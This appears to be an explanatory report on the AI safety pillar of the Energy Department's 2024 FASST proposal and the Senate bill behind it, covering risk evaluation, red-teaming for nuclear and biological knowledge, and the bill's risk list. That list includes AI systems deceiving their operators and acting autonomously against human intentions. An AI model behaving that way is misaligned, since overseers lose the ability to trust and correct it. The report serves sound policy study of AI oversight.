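# The AI Safety and Assurance Part of the Energy Department's FASST Proposal

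## What FASST was and where its safety pillar came from

FASST, short for Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, was a plan the US Department of Energy proposed in 2024. The department wanted to build large AI systems for science, energy and national security at its 17 national laboratories, with universities and companies as partners. Most of the plan was about making AI more useful to scientists. One part was about how to determine whether AI systems are safe, secure and reliable enough to use.

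The department divided the plan into four pillars, which FedScoop's *Energy highlights roadmap for FASST AI program* outlines. The first was data, which meant turning the output of the laboratories' instruments and simulations into datasets fit for training AI. The second was computing, which meant a new generation of more energy-efficient AI supercomputers. The third, officially titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI Models and Systems", covered working out what makes a large AI model trustworthy, but the laboratories would also have built the department's own large models under it. The fourth was applications, from battery materials and fusion to the upkeep of nuclear weapons.

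All of this depended on Congress, which funds a new program in two steps. An authorization is a law that permits an agency to run a program and may limit its spending. An appropriation is the law that supplies the money. If a program is authorized but receives no appropriation, little of it can be carried out. In 2024 FASST had neither and was still a proposal, with a request in the president's budget and a bill in the Senate.

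### Supercomputers and nuclear secrets

Besides its work on energy, the Department of Energy pays for much of the country's research in physics, chemistry and materials, and is responsible for the nuclear arsenal. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the department, maintains the warheads and tries to stop nuclear weapons and materials from spreading. The national laboratories do most of the department's scientific work. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the weapons laboratories. Others, such as Argonne and Oak Ridge, mainly do open science and let visiting researchers use their large machines. *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (2024), from Senator Lisa Murkowski's office, lists 35 of these "user facilities" and traces the laboratories' history back to the Manhattan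 Project, the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb.

The department's supercomputers are tied to its secret weapons work. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, weapons scientists had to assess ageing warheads largely by simulation, which takes enormous computers. The department kept buying them for both weapons work and open science. In 2022 it switched on Frontier at Oak Ridge, the world's first exascale machine, capable of a billion billion calculations per second. Large AI models need computers of roughly this size and a great deal of data, both of which the department had.

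Some of that data is classified, meaning that only people with a security clearance can see it because its release could damage national security. *AI for Science, Energy and Security*, a slide deck by Stevens, Carter and colleagues arguing for an AI program, called the department the world's largest producer of classified and unclassified scientific data. That claim deserves some caution because they worked for the laboratories that stood to gain, but few AI developers could say anything similar about classified data. The NNSA laboratories were also using AI in their own work. A Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee document describes their research on foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many tasks) for nuclear security and nonproliferation.

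The same expertise is useful for testing other people's AI. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, such as a set of chemistry problems with a scoring rule. Red-teaming is less structured, with people or programs deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, for instance by coaxing it into giving instructions it should refuse to give. Testers may do either in a testbed, a platform or facility where new hardware, software or models run under set conditions. Much of the worry concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and hazards. To judge whether a model's answer about bomb design is dangerous, a tester has to know whether it is correct, and for nuclear weapons the people who know work for the Energy Department or hold its clearances.

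### The laboratories' 2023 report

The idea for a large AI program came from the laboratories. In 2022 they ran a series of workshops guided by the NNSA and the department's Office of Science. The resulting report, Argonne National Laboratory's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023), is one of two laboratory reports that the 2024 Senate bill cites. Senior staff from six laboratories formed its program committee, including Rick Stevens of Argonne, who was involved in nearly every stage of this history. Well over a thousand researchers took part in these workshops and an earlier round in 2019.

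Most of the Argonne National Laboratory report's roughly 200 pages concern what AI could do for the department: fast approximations of slow simulations, robots that run experiments, and models that process the scientific literature. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users while the contributors were compiling the text, and this influenced the executive summary, which cites a pressing need to understand the unplanned abilities of language models and their risks to society. The summary also takes a list of dangers from an open letter by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence: errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for bad actors, and effects on jobs.

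The technical chapters treat safety mainly as an engineering question of trust. The laboratories had spent decades on two methods for deciding when to believe a simulation. Uncertainty quantification attaches a calculated margin of error to a prediction. Verification and validation check that a program computes what its designers intended and that its results match reality. Both work best on models derived from physical law, because these tend to hold beyond the data used to check them. A neural network has a far more flexible form and learns from examples, so it may go wrong once conditions differ from its training data. The contributors therefore wanted new theory to determine whether a dataset is large enough for its task, how sensitive a system is to errors or to an adversary, and within what range of conditions it performs as promised.

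They did not expect industry to do this work for them. They argued that the operator of a power grid needs error bars, while a company that sorts holiday photographs or interprets voice commands can do without them. The Argonne National Laboratory report gives the example of a self-guided AI system acting on an outdated picture of the grid. The system would be confident and wrong, with possibly catastrophic results, so the contributors wanted physical limits on what such a system may do.

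The document's strongest safety argument is a warning about testing. Once an AI system is certified as robust, people will build it into designs and infrastructure. If the certificate lacks a solid mathematical basis, they will encounter unexpected failures, perhaps because the model memorised its training examples instead of learning the general pattern, or because an adversary tampered with the data. The contributors judged such a certificate worse than having no certificate. That demanding standard applies equally to any government program that tests AI models and announces the results.

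The chapter on scale calls for checks on trustworthiness at every step, from choosing data to evaluating the finished model. Measuring the risk in a model's predictions usually means training or running a large ensemble of models and comparing the results. The chapter concludes that this checking might use more computing power than anything else in AI modelling, particularly for high-consequence decisions. For example, a control system for a grid full of rooftop solar panels, home batteries and electric cars has to account for uncertainty and still decide in time. The argument is reasonable, though it also favours institutions that own supercomputers.

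Ethics and safety policy get less room, in a chapter mostly about recruitment and training. The chapter calls for the department to lead on ethics and safety, and repeats a recommendation from roundtables held in late 2021 and early 2022 for an advisory framework on ethical questions in AI research. It adds that principles are of little use without guidance on how to carry them out. In its summary of the report, Argonne National Laboratory (2023) grouped these concerns, including validation, security and safety engineering, under the label "Responsible AI".

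In September 2023, Stevens raised the problem of alignment, which means getting an AI system to act on human values and intentions. Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023) quotes him saying that a research program would need scale, the ability to assess risk in current and future models, and fundamental research "on alignment and AI safety". He said that nobody yet knew how to measure alignment properly, and that finding out was a basic research task. This goal is broader than putting error bars on the department's own simulations, because it includes the kind of language models that companies were already selling.

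### Taking the report to Congress

Laboratory staff were by then using the report in congressional briefings, including one for the whole Senate in July 2023, although the department had no official position on a new initiative. *DOE labs pitch major AI R&D initiative to Congress* (Taylor, 2023) describes the plan as partly a successor to the Exascale Computing Project, the $1.8 billion effort behind Frontier and similar supercomputers. That project was about to end, and a departmental advisory committee had warned of "much anxiety" among its staff about what came next and of a risk that many would leave for private companies. These concerns help explain why the laboratories proposed something so large in the summer of 2023, though they don't make the safety argument wrong.

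At the Senate briefing, Stevens argued that only the department and the NNSA could responsibly develop AI with a strong focus on science, energy and national security. The laboratories were asking to do research on AI risk, but according to Taylor, Stevens also told senators that the department was probably not the right organisation to lead on monitoring and regulation.

### Executive Order 14110

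The department's first formal duties on AI risk came from Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1(b) required the Secretary of Energy to develop a plan for AI evaluation tools and testbeds within 270 days, and to carry it out as far as the law and available appropriations allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to test whether AI models can generate outputs that pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to work on models somewhat more capable than those of the day. The department also had to develop guardrails against the same risks and consult private AI laboratories, academics, civil society and outside evaluators.

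An executive order can assign work but can't appropriate money for it. Even so, the NNSA had begun evaluating and red-teaming models under the order by May 2024, according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. Some of the testing that people associate with FASST was therefore under way before FASST was announced, and could have legally continued without it for as long as the order stood.

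The Department of Energy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) Related to DOE's Responsibilities* (2024), published on 1 March 2024, concerned section 5.2(g) of the order, on electricity and climate. It was separate from this testing work, although its full title mentions "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI. The department asked how AI could make the grid more reliable, speed up permits for clean energy, and help forecast wildfires and floods. It also asked about data security, unlawful bias, and liability for decisions that algorithms make, but not about how to test a model for weapons knowledge. It said that it was handling the order's other topics separately, and it pointed respondents to the laboratories' 2023 report.

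The answers went into the Department of Energy's own report, *AI for Energy*. The laboratories published a companion with a confusingly similar name, Argonne National Laboratory's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Energy* (2024), which is the second report the Senate bill cites. It grew out of a December 2023 meeting of about 100 experts, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *AI for Energy Report 2024* (2024), and covers nuclear energy, the power grid, carbon management, energy storage and energy materials. Stevens was on its program committee too. Its subjects are closest to FASST's applications pillar.

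### May to November 2024

Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST on 7 May 2024 at an AI trade and policy fair in Washington. He asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". Helena Fu, who directed the department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, told Axios that the initiative would take on problems that private companies won't or can't invest in. FASST's stated aims included trustworthy and secure AI from the start. The president's budget request was $455 million, which one outside analyst called a starting point.

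On 10 July, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the Department of Energy AI Act (S. 4664) to write FASST into law. Manchin chaired the Senate energy committee, so the bill had a better start than most. The summary from Murkowski's office also lists four pillars, but it calls the third "AI Models and Systems" and puts the evaluation of AI risks into a separate program.

The department released its roadmap six days later, on 16 July. Its press release, *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), promises "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems". It says the same computers and models would give insight into how AI systems behave at scale and would promote safety, security, trustworthiness and privacy.

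On 12 September the department asked for public comments on FASST. In its reply, SIIA (2024), a trade group for the software and information industry, cited an estimate by Stevens that the initiative would need "on the order of 2,000 more staff" to develop and evaluate new models.

The Senate energy committee reported the bill on 21 November, sending it to the full Senate with a rewritten text called a committee substitute. By then the presidential election was over and the 118th Congress had about six weeks left. FASST still had no authorization and no appropriation of its own.

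## What the safety pillar and the Senate bill would have required

The Energy Department set out FASST's plans for AI safety in a short handout on the proposal's four pillars in July 2024, and Senators Manchin and Murkowski did so in a bill they introduced the same month. The handout was not binding, but the bill would have put legal duties on the Secretary of Energy. The handout presents safety mostly as something the department would learn about while building its own models. The bill includes the same plan, but most of what it would have changed about AI safety is in a separate program to evaluate the risks of AI systems in general.

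### The handout

Most of the safety pillar's text is about building frontier-class models for science, although its title suggests a testing program. Frontier-class models are comparable to the most advanced ones from private companies. The safety benefit is a by-product, in that building these models would give the department insight into how to "predict and manage emergent behaviors". An emergent behaviour is something a model does that its developers did not train it to do and may not have foreseen. Some of these behaviours appear only in large models.

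The handout's safety pillar is mostly a promise to make the department's own AI "safe, secure, and trustworthy", rather than an offer to test AI built by others. The Department of Energy's press release of 16 July has a similar subtitle, about "Safe, Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Systems" for discovery, energy research and national security.

There is still a decent argument for studying safety by building large models. Researchers who study a commercial model from outside usually see only its answers. A laboratory that trained its own model would have the training data and every intermediate version, and could repeat part of the training with one change to see its effect. If some behaviours appear only in large models, somebody has to build large models to study them, and few public institutions could afford to.

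The weakness is that the insight isn't guaranteed. A team with a deadline for a working fusion model may never have time to investigate why an early version misbehaved. It is also unclear how far lessons from a model trained on physics simulation output would apply to a chatbot trained on the internet. They would apply better if the laboratories' models were also language models, as some probably would have been.

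### Three definitions in the bill

The long title of the July text of the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) is about promoting the use of AI for the department's missions and doesn't mention safety, but the bill does define alignment, as a field of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems "behave in line with human intentions". Because this defines a research area, the Secretary could have used it to decide which projects to fund, but nobody could have used it to rule on whether a given model was aligned. It also doesn't specify whose intentions count. A developer, a user and the public may want different things from the same model, most obviously when the user wants help with a weapon. Limiting the definition to research is defensible, since Stevens had said in 2023 that nobody knew how to measure alignment.

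The bill defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, contains at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) and is useful in many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Executive Order 14110 uses nearly the same wording to define a "dual-use foundation model", a label for models with dangerous uses, but the bill's drafters dropped "dual-use" from the name. Taken literally, the bill's definition excludes harmless models. Its instruction to develop "best-in-class AI foundation models" would then be an instruction to develop models that could do serious harm, though it is unlikely that anyone intended this.

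"Frontier AI" covers the unexplored leading edge of research, including models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence, and any model with more than a trillion parameters. The first part of this definition changes as the field advances, but the parameter threshold is fixed. The threshold is a rough guide to capability, since a well-trained smaller model can outperform an older, larger one. The bill's program on AI risk avoids this problem because it applies to "artificial intelligence systems" of any size.

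### Five duties with a three-year deadline

Section 4(a)(2)(D) is the bill's version of the safety pillar. It would have given the Secretary three years from enactment to carry out five duties, only two of which are mainly about safety.

The first item on the list is the science needed for frontier AI, including "innovative concepts", applied mathematics, computer science, engineering and other disciplines. The laboratories' 2023 report had called for new theory on when to trust a neural network. Under this clause, the Secretary could have funded that theory, but could equally have funded work on training models faster.

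The next duty is to develop foundation models and other AI technologies for open science and national security. This would have put the handout's plan to build models into law. The summary from Senator Lisa Murkowski's office describes the whole pillar as developing, training, testing and validating foundation models, and does not mention safety. Testing and validation are part of assurance, but here they apply to the department's own products.

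The third clause covers "counter-adversarial artificial intelligence solutions", a phrase the bill does not define. The rest of the clause suggests that it means using AI to defend against other dangers. The phrase alone could also mean defences for AI systems, since "adversarial" in AI research often refers to inputs designed to fool a model. The Secretary was to use these tools to anticipate and counter biological and chemical threats, along with threats to energy security, critical infrastructure and the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. A program that detects intruders in a power company's network would fit. Such work may be valuable, but it does not establish whether an AI system is safe.

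The fourth clause covers safety research itself. It would have required research across the department's offices on the risks of AI, on alignment, and on what makes a system reliable, safe and trustworthy. The department would also have created data platforms for this work, some of them classified. Outside its definitions, the bill uses the word "alignment" only in this clause.

The department could already do some of this work. Under a law that took effect in January 2021, reproduced in Justia's *Department of Energy artificial intelligence research program* (2021), the Secretary must run an AI research program that, among other things, improves "the reliability of artificial intelligence methods" relevant to the department's mission. S. 4664 required FASST to be consistent with that program. A Secretary who wanted better error bars on a grid model needed money more than new authority. The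 bill added risk, safety and alignment as separate, named subjects, which would have made it harder for a later Secretary to treat them as optional. A separate House bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have rewritten the 2021 law.

The last clause, on responsible release and use, would have required the Secretary to develop the capabilities needed to implement AI safely and responsibly in the public and private sectors. Federal agencies and private entities could have used these capabilities to make sure that open-science models are released "responsibly, securely, and in the national interest". Classified models were to be managed securely and responsibly. Release deserves its own clause because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Of the five duties, this one reaches furthest into the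 private sector, but it would only have offered tools that companies could choose whether to use.

All five duties share a three-year deadline, which seems hard to enforce. A Secretary could show that a model exists by then, but whether "innovative concepts" exist or research on trustworthiness has got far enough is a matter of opinion. The bill also doesn't set an order for the duties or make release depend on the results of the safety research. The department could therefore have legally released a large scientific model in the first year and finished studying its risks in the third.

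### The AI risk program

Section 4(c), "AI Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Program", requires the Secretary to run a comprehensive program to "evaluate and mitigate safety and security risks" from AI systems. The program must both determine how serious the risks are and act to reduce them.

The Senate bill would have required the Secretary of Energy to consult five other officials on the risk program: the Secretaries of Homeland Security, Defense and Commerce, the Director of National Intelligence, and the Director of the National Security Agency, which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's secret networks. All five are national security officials, with Commerce a partial exception, and none would have had a veto. The Secretary would not have had to consult AI companies, academics, civil society or outside evaluators, all of whom Executive Order 14110 had told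 the department to involve in its own testing work. The bill did require the Secretary to consult industry and academic experts about shared datasets and computers, but not about the risk program.

The program's one definite product was a taxonomy, an organised list of types of risk. It had to cover safety and security risks from "artificial intelligence systems relevant to the missions of the Department". The word "relevant" could apply to the systems or to the risks. If it applies to the systems, the Secretary could have limited the list to AI that the department uses or might use. If it applies to the risks, the list would cover any company's chatbot that might help with a nuclear or grid-related threat. The second reading fits the risks named in the bill better, since several of them make most sense for general-purpose models, but a cautious Secretary could have defended the first.

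The July text names seven risks as a minimum, and the committee substitute that followed in November has nine:

| Ability that counts as a risk | July text | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Generating information at a given classification level | Included | Same |
| Helping to generate nuclear weapons information | Included | Same |
| Helping to generate CBRN, nonproliferation, critical-infrastructure and energy-security threats | Included, as "threats or hazards" | "Hazards" removed; "other economic, security, or energy threats" added |
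| Helping to generate malware and other cyber or adversarial threats to national security | Included | Covers adversarial "tactics, techniques, and procedures" |
| Undermining public trust in AI or in national security | Included | Same |
| Deceiving an operator or a computer system, or otherwise acting against their goals | Included | Same |
| Acting with little or no human intervention in ways that conflict with human intentions | Included | Same |
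| Being vulnerable to data compromise by malicious cyber actors | Absent | Added |
| Being vulnerable to another emerging or unforeseen risk that the Secretary identifies | Absent | Added |

Four of the original seven items are about what people might get from a model: secrets, weapons knowledge or malicious software. One of them covers classified information, which a model could produce without having read a secret document. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapons design counts as restricted from the moment it exists, whoever comes up with it, so a model that pieced it together from public physics papers would still create a legal and security problem.

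The entries on deception and autonomous action concern what a model might do by itself. They describe a failure of alignment without using the word, and they go well beyond Executive Order 14110's minimum list for the department, which covered only weapons, infrastructure and energy. They are also harder to test for than weapons knowledge. An expert can check whether an answer about chemistry is right, but to show that a model deceived someone, a tester needs evidence of what the model was doing apart from its words. The wording on deception is also loose. It extends to a system that acts "in opposition to the goals of a human operator", which, taken literally, would include a chatbot that refuses to help a terrorist. A working taxonomy would have had to separate the refusals developers want from unwanted disobedience.

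Public trust is the weakest entry. A model could damage trust by spreading false stories, failing in public, or doing badly in an honest government test, and only the first is plainly something to prevent. An agency that took the entry literally might have had a reason to keep bad test results quiet.

The bill covers a wider range of risks than the executive order, but its assignment is vaguer. The order set a 270-day deadline for a testing plan. The bill's risk program has no deadline of its own, although it was to be part of FASST, which the Secretary had to establish within 180 days. A statute would have been more durable, because a president can revoke an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law. But a reluctant Secretary could have complied with the bill by making only some effort to evaluate the seven risks it lists.

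The sponsors did not present the risk program as the main part of the bill. According to Senator Lisa Murkowski's office, the program's purpose was "to better inform future decision-making", so it was expected to produce information for others to act on. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Opening Statement* (2024), Manchin's prepared remarks for a committee meeting on 26 September, describes the bill as a comprehensive research and development program and points to China's spending on science and technology, but does not mention the risk program.

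### What the committee substitute changed

The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee adopted the substitute, which Manchin and Murkowski had proposed, on 19 November 2024. The committee's *Business Meeting to Consider Pending Legislation* (2024) records that members approved it by voice vote in a single batch with dozens of other bills, most of them about public lands and water. The committee cleared 75 pieces of legislation that day, which its *Energy and Natural Resources Committee Clears Record Amount of Pending Legislation* (2024) calls a record. LegiList (2024) shows that the committee sent the bill to the Senate without a written report, the document in which a committee normally explains its changes, so the reasons for the changes have to be inferred from the wording.

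Most of the edits in the substitute version of the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) concern security. The heading of the safety clauses becomes "safe, secure, and trustworthy", which matches the department's name for the pillar, although the bill's list of program components still has "safe and trustworthy". The substitute adds cybersecurity to the subjects of crosscutting research and cyber threats to the targets of counter-adversarial AI. The clause on open-science models now also covers how people operate and manage them after release. This is an improvement, because a model that was safe at release can become dangerous once users connect it to new tools or retrain it. The substitute also expands the duty to build foundation models by adding "applied energy" as a third field of use.

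The risk program's taxonomy now covers datasets as well as AI systems. This makes sense given the new entry on data compromise, because someone who steals a training dataset may get sensitive material out of it, and someone who alters it may change how the finished model behaves. Both new entries fit badly with the sentence that introduces them, which defines the risks as "abilities" of AI. Being vulnerable to an attack is not an ability. The drafting slip reflects a change of subject, since the July list was about harm that AI might do and the first addition is about harm that others might do to it.

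The final entry lets the Secretary add any "emerging or unforeseen risk", so the department would not have had to return to Congress whenever researchers found a new kind of failure. This changed little, because the July list was only a minimum and the Secretary could already have added to it. Removing "hazards" probably also mattered little in practice. On a strict reading, though, an AI system that causes an accidental chemical release fits the July text better than the November one, because a threat usually implies intent to harm and a hazard does not.

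Larger additions are outside the AI provisions. A new section on foreign visitors to the national laboratories states that about 40,000 foreign citizens, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, had access to the laboratories' premises, information or technology in fiscal year 2023. The department's counterintelligence office would have advised laboratories about visitors from certain countries who might be gathering information for a foreign power. The Secretary would have reported to Congress every quarter on how many such visitors got access, how often the office gave advice, and how often a laboratory went against it.

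The U.S. Senate substitute sets a first date for reporting on visitors (90 days after enactment), a schedule and three figures to report, but for AI risks it requires only a general annual report to Congress, with no specific figures on testing. The committee could have required the department to report, for example, the number of models it tested each year and the number in which testers found a serious problem, but it left the program's basic design as it was in July.

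The bill also called for at least eight AI research centres at the national laboratories. All were to speed up the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" deployment of AI, but none had to focus on safety or evaluation. By contrast, the substitute required the Secretary to ensure, as far as practicable, that at least one focused on applied energy. The substitute also removed the sums that the July text had authorized for FASST.

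### What neither version required

No company would have had to submit a model for testing. The Secretary was to "seek to establish partnerships" with private companies and nonprofit organisations, which could have declined without penalty, and to protect any information they shared. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reasonably classifies the bill as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector.

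The bill also set no thresholds, which are results fixed in advance that trigger some action, such as a score above which testers treat a model as dangerous. Legislators have good reason to keep such numbers out of a statute, since tests change faster than laws, but the bill did not require the Secretary to set any. Without thresholds, two officials can look at the same result and disagree about whether it is alarming.

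The findings could have stayed inside the government. The Secretary would have had to send Congress an annual report on each program's progress, findings and spending, with any recommendations for legislation, but the public and the developers would have had no right to the test results. This secrecy is sensible for nuclear and biological risks, because a detailed account of what a model got right could help someone who wants to cause harm. It is harder to justify for deception or autonomous behaviour, where other researchers need the details to check the work.

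If a test showed that a commercial model was dangerous, the department could have warned people and offered help, but it could not have made the company delay, change or withdraw the model. By comparison, a 2025 Senate bill for an evaluation program in the same department would require developers to take part, with penalties of at least $1 million a day, according to BillTrack50 (2025).

Not all of this was an oversight. S. 4664 was a research bill from an energy committee, and Stevens had told senators that the department was probably not the right body to lead on regulation. Voluntary testing also has advantages, since companies may share more with a scientific partner than with a regulator, and the program could have started without years of argument over rules. But these advantages depend on companies wanting to take part, and the most worrying companies may not want to.

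The bill also had no provision for independent testing. The same Secretary would have been responsible for building best-in-class models, releasing them and evaluating their risks. The bill allowed the department to separate its builders from its testers, with different managers and budgets, but did not require it. Nor did it require anyone outside the department to review tests of the department's own models.

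### From taxonomy to mitigation: the nuclear case

The strongest argument for giving the Energy Department this role is the risk that a model helps someone obtain nuclear weapons information, because the department itself has the relevant expertise. Tracing that risk through the program shows how much the Secretary would have had to decide.

The first step is the taxonomy, which the bill requires to include this risk. The bill does not define "assist" or "nuclear weapons information". A model that explains fission at the level of a school textbook assists in some sense, so the Secretary would have had to decide where ordinary physics ends and the risk begins, and whether to grade cases by severity. The Secretary would also have had to sort out how this risk overlaps with others, because the same answer might count as generating classified information and as a CBRN threat.

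The bill assigns the risk program only to the Secretary, who could have given the work to the NNSA, another office or several at once. The bill's definition of the department includes the NNSA, which was already testing models, according to Axios. The Secretary would also have decided when to consult the five other officials and what to do if they disagreed. The Commerce Department's view would have mattered in particular because Commerce ran the US AI Safety Institute, another federal body for testing advanced models.

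The Secretary would have chosen which companies to ask for access to their models, but each company could have refused. The department could always test its own models and any that developers had published for download. To test an unreleased commercial model, it would have needed the company's agreement, including on the level of access. Testing through the public chat window shows what an ordinary user can get, while testing a version without safety filters shows what information the model contains and what a skilled attacker might extract. Only the developer can supply that version.

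The bill provides for testbeds and benchmarks but leaves the Secretary to settle everything that gives a test result its meaning, including the questions, which experts may see the answers, and what to compare the results with. If a model tells a user nothing that a good library wouldn't, the added risk is small even when every answer is correct. Testers might instead compare a group of people who use the model with a similar group who don't. How large a difference should cause concern is again a question of where to set the threshold.

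If the testers concluded that the model gave real help, the duty to mitigate would have applied, but the bill did not define "mitigate." The Secretary could have held back one of the department's own models, retrained it or limited it to cleared staff. For a company's model, the department could have told the developer what it had found, suggested better safeguards, tested the next version and informed the other agencies. The bill left the choice of steps to the Secretary and did not require even a warning to the developer.

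Other laws might have helped in this one case. The Atomic Energy Act lets the government ask a court to block the disclosure of restricted nuclear information, as it did in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb. It is unclear whether a judge would treat the release of an AI model the same way, and the government has no equally direct power for most of the other risks on the list.

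The department has since continued this kind of work. The U.S. Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?*, now at the web address printed on the FASST handout, says the department is developing adversarial testing against CBRN threats and cyber threats to the power grid. S. 4664 would have legally required the department to run such a program and report on it to Congress every year. The Secretary would have decided how much of the nuclear findings to include, and the bill would have given no one the power to compel a company to act on them.

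## The case for placing AI assurance in the Energy Department, and the objection that industry was ahead

FASST's supporters spent about a year arguing that the Energy Department should test chatbots, though it was not an obvious place to do so. They made their case mainly at a Senate energy committee hearing on 7 September 2023, a House hearing that December, and a second Senate hearing on 12 September 2024. They seldom separated assurance from the rest of the plan, so a single speech may argue for testing AI, building AI and staying ahead of China.

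Four arguments for FASST bear on assurance: the government needs its own experts, only the department has the relevant weapons knowledge, using existing laboratories costs less than creating a new institution, and people who build large models learn how they behave. Together, these arguments make a much better case for having the department test other people's AI than for having it build frontier models in the name of safety.

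### Experts who do not sell AI

The argument for public expertise assumes that governments will set or endorse standards for AI. Those standards are useful only if the tests behind them measure the right thing, so someone has to check the tests. AI companies know their own models best, but they have a financial interest in the results. The government therefore needs technical experts who are independent of the companies.

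Turk (2023), in *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk*, argued that companies invest according to their markets and customers, while the government can help limit the harm to everyone else. Stevens (2023), in *Testimony of Rick Stevens*, proposed that the department develop technical methods of risk assessment, which regulators could then use. Some of this work had begun by December, when Fu (2023), in *Testimony of Helena Fu*, told a House committee that the department was working with the Commerce Department on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

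Stevens also argued that the testers should own supercomputers because manual evaluation could not keep up with the number of AI models. According to the transcript in Rev's *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, Stevens told senators that more than 1,000 large language models were in circulation in the United States and over 100 in China. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had written a framework for managing AI risk that relied largely on people to judge whether a model was trustworthy. The laboratories would have to use their supercomputers, and other AI systems, to do much of the testing.

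The numbers probably overstate the problem. Only a few of those thousand models could have been near the frontier, and questioning a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Automated testing also needs experts, because if one AI system grades another's answers about weapons, someone who knows the right answers has to check the grader.

The argument for public expertise is still sound, but it isn't specific to the Energy Department. Writing standards is NIST's job. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked how the department and NIST would work together, Stevens said talks were going well and NIST was taking part in the laboratories' working groups on risk assessment. On that account, the laboratories would supply methods and computing power to the rest of the government, which is a smaller role than being the home of AI assurance.

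### Knowledge that companies cannot have

A more specific argument is that the Energy Department must do the testing, or at least take part in it, because it holds the secrets needed to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons.

Turk wrote that industry alone "cannot be fully aware of the relevant risks and threats", because much of the information belongs to the intelligence agencies and the national security laboratories. Turk added that the department was already studying how AI might shorten the time a country needs to develop a nuclear weapon. The NNSA was also working with companies to analyse their models' output and develop safeguards.

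This argument is hard to answer for nuclear weapons but weaker for the other risks supporters applied it to. The example that most alarmed Manchin was biological. He described an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA, and named suppliers unlikely to screen orders.

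Manchin asked what the department could do about this. Turk replied that it could help, along with the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, and acknowledged that other agencies already had many biodefence programs. Another witness, Anna Puglisi of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out that getting from a genetic sequence to large-scale harm takes a lot of biology. To judge how much a chatbot helps with those later steps, the government needs biologists, many of whom work outside the Energy Department.

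Turk reasonably replied that the laboratories also work for other agencies and that the department has its own intelligence branch, so it could bring the specialists together. But that makes the department a convenient place for biological testing, whereas it is nearly the only place for nuclear testing.

The department's access to secrets is also an advantage only if it can protect them. Senator John Barrasso, the committee's senior Republican, supported AI work at the department but had serious doubts about its security. At the 2024 hearing he cited a report by the company Strider Technologies on Chinese recruitment of scientists from Los Alamos, and said that the department had "failed to take the China threat seriously". Turk had defended the department's record in 2023, saying that it places extra restrictions on six sensitive technologies, including AI (Taylor, 2023, *Manchin Seeks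 to Expand DOE Role in AI Research*).

Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy analyst who otherwise admired FASST, warned Axios of a related danger. If the department alone held the government's classified models, an adversary who broke in would have "a single point of attack" for extracting the secrets in them. This is a reason for caution about training models on classified data, but it applies much less to testing a commercial model, which has not learned those secrets from the department.

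### The laboratories already exist

Manchin's favourite argument was about cost. Assurance needs powerful computers, scientists and secure sites. Taxpayers had already paid for these at the laboratories, and a new institution would have to acquire them again. In a July 2024 statement that MeriTalk quotes, he said that using the laboratories "instead of starting from scratch" would save public money and let the government move quickly. Turk made the same point by comparing the effort with the Manhattan Project and saying that this time the country was "not starting from zero".

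Turk also thought the laboratories could compete for staff. He admitted to senators that companies would pay much more. But he said the laboratories had more flexibility than an agency of civil servants, and that the world's fastest supercomputer was a "pretty nice attractor".

The figures for FASST as a whole look large. Defense One's *Senators seek to advance AI capabilities at national labs* puts the bill's original authorization at $12 billion over five years. Stevens estimated that the project would need 2,000 additional staff, a figure SIIA cited. That is about twice the size of a leading AI research group, which his testimony puts at around 1,000 researchers and developers. The existing workforce of 70,000 evidently didn't include enough of the people the project needed.

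Most of these costs come from building. Testing can start with the people and machines the department already has. Fu told the House committee in December 2023 that the department was conducting red-teaming tests, months before it had a budget request or a bill for FASST. The thrift argument is therefore much stronger for assurance than for the larger program that supporters applied it to, where it is weak.

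The case for the Energy Department had another difficulty by 2024. According to Taylor, Manchin had urged Congress at the first hearing to build on existing programs "rather than creating duplicate new programs at other agencies". But the Commerce Department had since set up the US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, so the AI risk program in Manchin's own bill could have become the duplicate. Supporters could reply that the institute was young and would need the laboratories' weapons experts anyway, but the laboratories could lend it those experts without a second program.

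### Learning by building

FASST's most distinctive safety argument was that the department would learn about large models by building them, and could then make them safer. The department used this reasoning in its handout, and Axios reported that one purpose of FASST's foundation models was to identify the markers of trustworthiness.

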